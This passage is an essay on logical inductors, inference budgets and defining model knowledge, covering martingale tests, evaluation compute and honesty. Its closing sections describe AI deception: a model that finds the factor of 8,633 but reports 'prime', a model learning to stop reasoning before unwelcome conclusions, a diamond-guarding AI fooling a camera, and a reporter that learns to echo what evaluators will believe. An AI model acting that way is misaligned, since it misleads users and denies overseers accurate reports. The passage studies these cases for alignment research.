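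With many statements, each order can depend on all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist if orders change continuously with prices. MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which TradingFirm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than $1, so TradingFirm can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the traders in the firm.

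Requiring a trader's order to change continuously with the price also deals with paradoxes, such as a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. A continuous order has to pass through zero between buying and selling, and a logical inductor's prices for such statements approach 50 cents.

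### A distant digit of π

Let φₙ be the statement that digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. The statement is short to write, but known methods need at least roughly 10ⁿ steps to compute the digit, which is far too many to run on day n.

If no efficient method can predict these digits, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 10%. This follows from a theorem about statements that are pseudorandom with frequency p, which means that the fraction of true statements tends to p in any infinite selection made by a polynomial-time rule, even if the rule uses the market's prices. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy shares at those times and gain about 2 cents per share on average.

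The prices can follow a pattern long before the proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program lists theorems ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(ψₙ) approaches 1, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves it for that input, and the market's prices come to predict it for new inputs before the program finishes. They compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

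Prices also reflect relationships between statements whose truth is still unknown. For example, exactly one of the ten statements that each give a different value for digit number 10ⁿ is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

The price of any single statement converges as the days pass. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. The limit is 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable statements, and strictly between 0 and 1 for statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The price of "digit number 10²⁰ is a 7" may stay near 10% for a very long time, but it must eventually go to 0 or 1.

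A logical inductor also doesn't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If f(n) is a later day, then as n grows, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the inductor's day-n expectation of the price on day f(n). For the digit, a 10% chance that the price will rise to 1 and a 90% chance that it will fall to 0 average out to 10%.

A reasoner can expect its later beliefs to match its current ones on average and still not trust them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner who assigns φ a 50% probability and expects to become certain of whichever answer is false. Its expected later probability is also 50%, but it clearly doesn't trust its later beliefs. A further theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that its later price for φ would be above p, its present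 price would become at least p. The theorem has to blur the later price slightly, because an inductor that knew the exact price could outguess itself on paradoxical statements.

### The budget in place of the day

To apply this to a language model, one can replace the day with an inference budget b, counted in tokens or loops, and let P_b(φ) be the probability the model gives to φ at that budget. A model can then reasonably give a 10% chance that some digit of π is a 7 at one budget and 100% at another, although the definition of π settles the digit. The theory also separates ignorance from error. If the model has no way to compute the digit, 10% is a good answer and 90% is a bad one, even if the digit turns out to be a 7.

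The guarantees don't carry over, because they concern what happens as n goes to infinity. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor. So no finite set of answers from a language model could show whether it meets the criterion. There can also be no general formula for how long to wait. If a computable function gave, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price stayed within a chosen distance of 1, we could use it to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible.

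The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

Another difference is that a logical inductor updates the prices of all statements on the same schedule. On day n, the traders see every price and can act on any mismatch. A language model usually uses its computing time on one question at a time, so it may assign φ a probability of 60% after 1,000 tokens and, in a separate chain of thought, assign not-φ 60% as well, because neither chain has access to the other. A logical inductor can't concentrate on a chosen question as a language model can, because its algorithm has no way to select one.

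Trusting a model's later beliefs over its earlier ones also requires evidence that the later ones are more reliable. Claude Opus 4, for example, answered the question about an apple and an orange less reliably after long chains of thought.

Finally, developers don't train language models to be unexploitable. Training a model to predict text rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, but it doesn't directly compare the model's answers about φ and not-φ. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes adding this comparison to training, using Dutch books by bettors with limited computing power as an objective. It notes that an earlier project computed Dutch books against language models only to measure their coherence. Rewarding a model for giving the same answer in repeated samples is different, because a model can assign 60% to both φ and not-φ every time.

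### Do separate answers fit together?

The simplest test resembles the trade in φ and not-φ. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, added the probabilities that four small open models gave to a conclusion and to its negation, for 204 logic problems. The premises could leave the conclusion undecided, so a sum below 1 wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a model could then look coherent by committing to neither answer, and a ranking by coherence alone would have put the model that abstained most in first place. A logical inductor can't avoid commitment indefinitely. If it gave every statement and its negation 50% forever, no trader could profit from the pair, but one could still profit by buying shares in theorems at half price.

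*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which relates the probability of an event to its probability under each possible circumstance. If rain has a 40% chance, and a match has a 90% chance of being cancelled in rain and 10% otherwise, then the chance of cancellation must be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and tended to accompany wrong answers, but was unrelated to the length of the reasoning. The results therefore give no evidence that longer thinking makes a model's beliefs more consistent with each other, as more days do for a logical inductor.

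A model may have beliefs even if they are not strictly coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 differently worded questions. The cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with unknown results. The model had to give a probability in some questions and make a decision in others. The decision questions expressed the same stakes as a probability threshold, as a bet, or by stating how bad each of two kinds of error would be.

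For the most capable models, one number predicted the other answers well, ranking cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time (chance would give 50%). The probability such a model stated when asked recovered over 90% of this predictive power, so it is a reasonable measure of P_b(φ). Weaker models were less predictable and often changed their decisions when the wording changed. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet.

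### Does thinking move beliefs in a predictable direction?

A reasoner who uses all the available information can't predict which way its own belief will move. If it could, it should already have changed that belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Similarly, a logical inductor expects no net change in its beliefs.

Trial division shows that the property holds on average over many numbers, but not for each number. A random four-digit number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 has a 70.5% chance of being composite. Dividing by the primes up to 13 finds a factor for about 52% of these numbers, which raises the probability to 100%. For the other 48%, the probability falls to about 38.5%, so the average is still 70.5%. For 8,633, the probability falls until the last division finds the factor 89, and repeating the calculation gives the same result every time. A fair test therefore has to average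 over many questions, because repeated chains of thought on one mathematical question may all have good reason to move the probability in the same direction.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting a line to the change in belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

If beliefs satisfy the martingale property, the slope M is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. For instance, with M = 0.10 and a constant of −0.05, a belief of 80% rises to 83% and one of 20% falls to 17%.

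They tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o, one of the six, was also the judge. It read all the models' reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each stage. The table shows the slope per step of reasoning when the models received no special instructions.

| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper acceptance |
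|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Fifty-one of the 54 slopes for chains of thought were positive, counting runs where the models were told to think critically or to stick to their first view. Telling the models to think critically made little difference on average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

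A positive slope could mean that the first belief was too cautious rather than that the thinking was biased. If statements that a model first puts at 60% turn out to be true 80% of the time, thinking should raise its belief in them. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because steeper slopes in forecasting went with less accurate probabilities. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. The results for conference papers don't establish the same link, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

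Random errors in reading the beliefs can't explain the positive slopes either, since they push the slope down. Suppose a model's belief never moves, the beliefs on different questions have a variance of 0.04, and each reading adds an independent error with a variance of 0.01. A belief that was read too high at the start will usually seem to fall, and the slope will be −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. Systematic errors are a greater worry. If models write tentatively at first and firmly at the end, GPT-4o could misread a change of tone as a change of belief. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each person judged 20 problems or fewer.

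The models in this study are now old, and He and colleagues didn't systematically examine models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The only such model in the table, R1, had a smaller slope on all three sets than V3, which comes from the same base model, but one pair is too little evidence to show that the training helped.

### Newer tests and what they can miss

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same regression to agents working on biochemical tasks, and corrects for random errors using an earlier reading of each belief. It also tests how much beliefs move in total. For a rational reasoner, the expected sum of squared changes in a probability p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty. The digit of π that has a 10% chance of being a 7 is an example. Learning the answer moves the belief by 0.9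 a tenth of the time and by 0.1 otherwise, so the expected squared change is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero. If a model wavered back and forth before reaching the answer, its squared changes would add up, on average, to more than the fall in uncertainty.

A model whose beliefs never changed, whatever it calculated, would pass both tests, because they check only whether changes in belief are justified on average. A logical inductor's beliefs couldn't stay fixed like this, since traders would profit by betting on theorems to which it gave too low a probability.

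*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a series of answers from a model that can read its earlier answers. If the property holds, the model's probabilities must converge to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. Unlike the limit of a logical inductor, this limit can be wrong even for a provable statement, because nothing in the series supplies a proof.

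The belief a model reaches also depends on which chain of thought it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several chains on the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which chain the model had written. P_b(φ) is therefore a spread of probabilities, whereas a logical inductor has a single price for φ each day.

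A model may raise different considerations in different chains, or it may just defend its first guess in each one. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the second possibility as "hypothesis lock-in", in which the model samples an initial answer and its later reasoning is unlikely to contradict it. Suppose a model starts with "yes" 60% of the time and always ends up 95% confident in its first guess. Its final probability of "yes" averages 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%, almost the same as the initial 60%. This model would pass the martingale test if we measured from before the first guess, but it would look entrenched if we measured from the opening words of its reasoning, which already lean one way. If its first guesses are right 60% of the time, its 95% confidence is far too high wherever we start measuring, and only a comparison with the true answers would reveal this.

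## Which budget a definition of model knowledge should fix

Someone who says that a model knows a proof might mean that the model can state it at once, or that thousands of copies of the model could find it in four days. Anyone defining model knowledge has to specify the computing budget, or explain why the definition doesn't need one.

### Writing the definition out

A claim about what a model knows depends on five choices: the model M, down to its version; the set of questions Q; the budget b; the wordings W(q) in which someone may ask each question q; and a reliability threshold τ. Let a(q, w, b) be the chance that M answers q correctly in wording w at budget b. Then

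K(b) = { q in Q : a(q, w, b) > τ for every w in W(q) }.

The condition "for every" follows Calderon and colleagues, whose test of knowing a fact uses four questions and a τ of 0.5. They treat a question and its reverse as tests of one fact, but for calculations it is better to separate them, since answering "What are the prime factors of 8,633?" takes much more computation than answering its reverse, "What is 89 × 97?"

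Experimenters can only estimate a(q, w, b) from samples. With eight gradable answers per wording, a model needs at least five correct to score above 0.5. If the answers are independent, a model with a true rate of 40% on every wording passes one wording about 17% of the time, but all four only about once in a thousand tries. If the true rate is 60%, the question belongs in K(b), yet the model passes all four wordings only about 12% of the time. Requiring a pass on all four wordings therefore excludes lucky guesses, but also many questions that the model usually gets right.

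A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only for open questions, such as "Name a prime factor of 8,633", because random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right 50% of the time.

### Six ways to choose the budget

The smallest budget is **a single forward pass**. It matters to anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning, because a model can do whatever fits in one pass without writing anything down. But it is too strict as a definition of knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 always multiplied six-digit numbers correctly when it wrote out its working, and a person who needs paper for the same problem still knows how to multiply. The amount of computation in one pass also varies, since filler tokens and loops both add to it.

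A second rule counts **the computation the model used to produce the behaviour**. A model that predicts what a tampered camera will show must take the tampering into account, so it should be able to report the tampering with little extra computation. The rule has to cover what the model worked out, not just how much computation it used. A model that writes a 2,000-token poem uses enough computation to factor 8,633, but it doesn't know the factors as a result.

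Learned habits are the hardest case for this rule. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to play in one pass some moves that earlier versions had found by searching. Suppose the AI guarding the diamond learned to fool the camera in the same way. The search that found the trick happened during training, and the finished network might not work out that the camera will show a false picture. If it doesn't, then by this rule the model deceives people without knowing it, while a model that planned the same trick from scratch would know.

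A definition could instead fix **the budget the model has in deployment**. Users receive answers produced under this budget, so it is a fair basis for judging a product. But an operator can change the budget without changing the model. Under this definition, lowering the effort setting would remove knowledge the model had the day before, and a developer could make a model count as not knowing an inconvenient fact by capping its thinking. The definition also underestimates what someone who stole the model could get from it by running it for longer.

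Counting **everything the model could ever derive** as knowledge avoids an arbitrary limit on computation, but it brings back the problem of logical omniscience. Given unlimited time and memory, a model that can divide could factor any 2,048-bit number, so it would count as already knowing the private keys of much of the internet. The definition is still a cautious assumption for someone who wants to keep a conclusion secret and can't predict how much computation others will spend.

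**A fixed limit**, such as a million tokens or one dollar, rules that out. Cryptographers describe security this way, rating a key by the number of steps needed to break it. Applying the same limit to every model also makes models comparable. But the limit can affect the result more than the model does. If the limit is in dollars, a price cut can make more answers count as known even though the model hasn't changed. If it is a million tokens, an answer that takes 999,999 tokens counts as known and one that takes 1,000,001 does not.

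The last option is to fix no budget and report **the whole curve**, meaning K(b) for every b. This keeps the information that the other rules discard, but it can't settle a yes-or-no dispute by itself. If investigators ask whether the AI knew that the diamond was gone, the answer "from 1,500 tokens upward" helps only if they also decide how many tokens the AI should have used.

Reducing the curve to one number brings the arbitrary choice back. *LLM Complexity* plots accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget, takes the area under the curve as a share of the maximum, and subtracts it from 1. On budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, a problem whose accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at 4,000 tokens scores about 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway along the logarithmic scale. A problem with 50% accuracy at every budget also scores 0.5. The measure is still useful for ranking tasks, since it ranked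 twelve tasks similarly across five models (average rank correlation 0.83), but it can't show the budget at which an answer enters K(b).

### The same cases under every rule

The table applies the rules to six cases, assuming a deployment budget of 2,000 tokens and a threshold of a million. The behaviour in question is an immediate answer, except in the camera case, where it is predicting the video. The table also assumes that the model has not memorised any factors, finds them by trial division, and can predict the video within 2,000 tokens.

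| Case | One pass | Computation spent | Deployment | Ever derivable | Cost threshold | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recalled at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the first pass |
| Fact recalled only after thinking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | From perhaps 100 tokens |
| A prime factor of 8,633 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the 24th division |
| Factors of a 2,048-bit number | No | No | No | Yes | No | Beyond any practical budget |
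| Tampered camera | Only if it predicts in one pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the cost of the prediction |
| Navier–Stokes proof | No | No | No | Yes | No | One success at about 130 billion tokens |

The first five rules classify the fact recalled after thinking and the factor of 8,633 the same way, although the model had stored the fact and had to derive the factor. No choice of budget can distinguish recall from derivation, which requires a different kind of test, such as the encoding tests of Calderon and colleagues.

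The entry for the proof is the least certain, because the agents had outside help and the model changed during the run. Under the second rule, the verdict also changes after the run, because a system that has just written a proof has already done the computation needed to report it.

### Budgets have no common unit

Tokens, the obvious unit for a threshold or a curve, are a poor measure of how much work a problem requires. *LLM Complexity* compared the number of tokens five models used on twelve tasks with the tasks' time complexity, which describes how the number of steps in a standard algorithm grows with input size. The rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21. On lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting, which is easy for an ordinary program, than at subset sum, which has no known fast method. This is probably because a sorted list takes many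 tokens to write out and gives many chances for mistakes, while the model could often find a correct subset without trying them all.

Evaluators also set limits in different units. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). To compare their budgets with the usual ones, they had to convert limits on turns and hours into tokens, based on their own runs. They estimate that 250 turns on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro come to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a test of working at a command line, to about 7.3 million. A limit in tokens can also be ambiguous. The paper gives the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, as 64,000 output tokens in one place and as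 64,000 total tokens, which include the text that a model reads, in another.

The same total number of tokens can also produce very different scores depending on how an experimenter divides it among runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run of 5 million tokens solved 41.7% of the questions on average. When McFadyen and colleagues split the 5 million across ten runs, at least one run was right on 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did better with a single long run. The scores for ten runs assume that something can pick out the right answer, which the model may be unable to do.

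A budget is therefore better described by four things: loops per token, tokens per chain, number of chains, and the method for choosing among the chains' answers. One budget is clearly larger than another only if it uses the same method and is at least as large in each of the other three. Neither one chain of 16,000 tokens nor sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens is clearly the larger budget, so the "curve" is a surface with several dimensions.

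### A measured score is a lower bound

If the model fails with all these entries fixed, it might still have succeeded with a different prompt or a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points, averaged across models and conditions. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Neither result establishes an upper limit, because they used one simple set-up and other ways to spend the tokens might work better.

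The token budget has a large effect on estimates of models' cybersecurity ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models on its set of narrow cyber tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks faster at the larger budget, where the trend across a year of new models was about 60% steeper.

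In March 2026, AISI reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same amount. If ten doublings add 20 percentage points, the first five add about 10 points and use 31 times the original budget in extra tokens, while the last five add about 10 more and use 992 times. Few evaluators can afford to follow such a curve until it levels off.

Some measured scores are too high rather than too low. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and, in one condition, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Each "incorrect" gives the model information it could not have worked out on its own, so only the results without feedback can count toward K(b). A score is a lower bound on what a model knows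 only if the test supplies none of the answer and excludes lucky guesses.

### Right at this budget, or right at some point

Larger budgets can also remove answers from K(b), as when Claude Opus 4 became less reliable on a question about two pieces of fruit after long reasoning. One can avoid this by definition, using a cumulative set,

K*(b) = the union of K(b′) over all budgets b′ up to b,

which can only grow.

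McFadyen and colleagues score individual runs in a similar way. On tests with right and wrong answers, a run gets credit from the moment it first submits a correct answer, even if the model later replaces it, so their curves can't fall. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered solve rates on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Solve rates didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers.

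K(b) describes what a user receives from a model that stops at b. K*(b) describes what someone could receive with a perfect rule for when to stop. The gap between them measures the value of such a rule. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of this gap on some tests. K*(b) is nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, because a model that changes its answer once has given both possible answers and so counts as right either way.

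### What training does to the budget

Training lets models reach answers with smaller budgets, sometimes much smaller ones. *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks*, an online news item citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro at low effort than earlier Claude models did at maximum effort. The names of effort settings therefore can't serve as units of budget across versions.

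AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A new model's K(b) can therefore be larger than the old model's without containing all of it.

Training can also separate an answer from the reasons for it. A model that once found the factor 89 of 8,633 by division might learn to say "composite" at once, without computing a factor. It then needs a smaller budget to answer, but its computation no longer contains the evidence. Under the second rule, the new model knows less about why 8,633 is composite than the old one did when it gave the same answer.

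### How evaluators reported budgets in 2026

By mid-2026, some evaluators had begun to treat the budget as part of the result. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, according to a briefing covered on July 3 in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI reports how reliably a model succeeds and the hardest tasks the model can reach at each budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as the budget rises.

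*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the computation and number of samples required, the tokens, money and time used, and any difference between the planned and actual resources. The last item matters because a model can use far less than its limit. For example, Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* lists maximum effort, a cap of 128,000 output tokens, an average cost of $0.89 per test and a latency of 334.54 seconds. Readers can compare the cost and latency with another model's, but neither the effort setting nor the cap shows how many tokens the model used for an answer.

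Developers' system cards, the documents that report tests of a new model, tend to give a named thinking setting together with a token limit. The online wiki jc-aiwiki summarises the standard configuration for Claude Opus 4.8 as adaptive thinking at maximum effort, with results averaged over five trials and a context of up to a million tokens. "Adaptive" means that the model determines how much it thinks, so the number of thinking tokens can vary between questions.

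Token budgets and effort settings are easy to misreport, as two corrections show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 first described one evaluation as having "a 1M token limit" and later changed this to "an unlimited token budget". An unlimited budget isn't a value of b, so placing the score on a curve requires knowing how many tokens the model used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". If that difference isn't due to chance, more effort made the result worse, and reporting only the max-effort score would have understated the model's ability.

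### When a wrong answer is dishonest

Three models might each wrongly tell a user that 8,633 is prime. One answers at once, another stops after 23 divisions, and the third finds the factor 89 but says "prime" anyway.

Only the third seems to be lying, and only the rule based on computation spent separates it from the other two. If knowledge means what a model can answer in one pass from the bare question, all three made honest errors, including the one that found the factor. If it means what the model could answer at its deployment budget, within a generous limit on computation, or with unlimited time, all three withheld something they knew. The whole curve can't be used to decide whether any of them lied until someone chooses a budget.

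Honesty is therefore best judged by what a model has worked out with the computation it has already spent. A quick wrong answer is a failure to report if the model has worked out the right one, and otherwise it is an error. Telling the two apart requires evidence from the written reasoning or the activations, though a probe of the activations can find information that the model doesn't use.

This standard is too lenient by itself, because a model can satisfy it by not thinking. If training penalises unwelcome conclusions, a model might learn to stop reasoning before it reaches them, and every answer would still match what it had worked out. Comparing its answers with K(b) at the deployment budget would expose the problem, because the model would be giving wrong answers that it could have corrected with its normal allowance of thinking.

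Whether the model should have thought longer depends on the stakes. After 23 primes have failed to divide a number like 8,633, there is about a 0.84% chance that the number is composite, and dividing by 89 would settle whether it is. If a wrong answer would cost the user $1,000, that last division is worth about $8.40, far more than the cost of the few tokens it takes. A model that stops anyway can avoid misleading the user by reporting that it has not finished checking.

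An AI that conceals what it has worked out fails in a different way from one that doesn't work out what it could and should have. A developer can set the budget for the second failure in advance, for instance by requiring a certain amount of checking before an AI declares the diamond safe.

### Definitions that treat inference as free

Philosophical definitions of knowledge seldom include a budget, and some require an infinite one. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five of them to language models. Under the strictest, tb-knowledge, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. Mathematical truths follow from any statement, so a model would have to believe every theorem to know that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

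Another of the five definitions, p-knowledge, is more practical. It requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. For example, Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. But restricting the definition to relevant consequences doesn't limit the computation, because a number's factors are highly relevant to whether it is prime and can still be very hard to find. The formal definition of p-knowledge also refers to tb-knowledge, so, read literally, it brings back all the other consequences.

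The remaining three definitions don't require a model to believe what follows from its beliefs. The first requires a true belief with a justification that people can at least partly interpret, the second requires the statement to be in the model's store of knowledge, and the third requires a true belief that arises only from aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought might supply the justification for the first. If so, a model could give a correct answer in one pass but know it, under that definition, only after writing out its reasons. They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two professions preferred different definitions, so appealing to the ordinary meaning of "know" won't settle which budget to use.

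*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also ignores the computation that inference requires. It represents the world as a diagram of causally linked variables. An agent observes some of them, and its beliefs about the rest are the probabilities that follow from its own model of the world. An honest answer is the value that the agent's model makes most probable given what the agent observes. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an agent with more computation might draw better inferences, but assumes that all agents make optimal use of their world models.

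This assumption amounts to the fourth rule. Under it, an agent that observes the digits of 8,633 and has a correct model of arithmetic must give "composite" a probability of 1, so answering "prime" is dishonest even if the agent has had no time to divide. Friedl and colleagues write that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable for real agents with limited knowledge. That holds if inference takes no computation, but an agent with limited computation may be unable to find the value that its own model makes most probable, such as the factors of a 2,048-bit number.

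Their main result doesn't depend on how much computation inference takes. They prove that if developers train an agent only through feedback on its behaviour, the agent may reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting its own beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and training doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent reproduces them. Limited computation adds a further difficulty, because feedback that marks an answer wrong doesn't distinguish a model that concealed the truth from one that hadn't worked it out.

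### The budget implied by ARC's reporter

Christiano and colleagues come closest to the second rule, since their reporter shares the predictor's computation and their informal signs of knowledge concern computation the predictor has already done. One of these signs requires that the feature tracking the fact be the reason this particular prediction is better than it would otherwise be. A predictor meets this standard if it predicts the false picture because it has represented the tampering.

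They don't hold the predictor responsible for everything that follows from its observations. If it sees an encrypted message, the original text may follow from what it has observed but could be prohibitively hard to work out. An honest reporter couldn't give that text, just as it couldn't give the factors of a 2,048-bit number.

The reporter still needs some computation of its own to translate the predictor's work into words. If the predictor tracks 10¹³ variables, answering even a simple question might mean consulting a great many of them. The whole system must run in about the same time as the original predictor, which limits how much translation the reporter can do. If translation took longer than prediction, the reporter could exceed the time limit just by revealing something the predictor had already worked out.

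Besides leaving the reporter uninformed, a tighter limit could teach it to give false answers. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for its own computation and for how much of the predictor's computation it waits for, in the hope that an honest answer would be available earlier than a simulation of what people will believe. Their counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for finishing late could learn to answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, which in this case would be before the predictor had worked out the theft.
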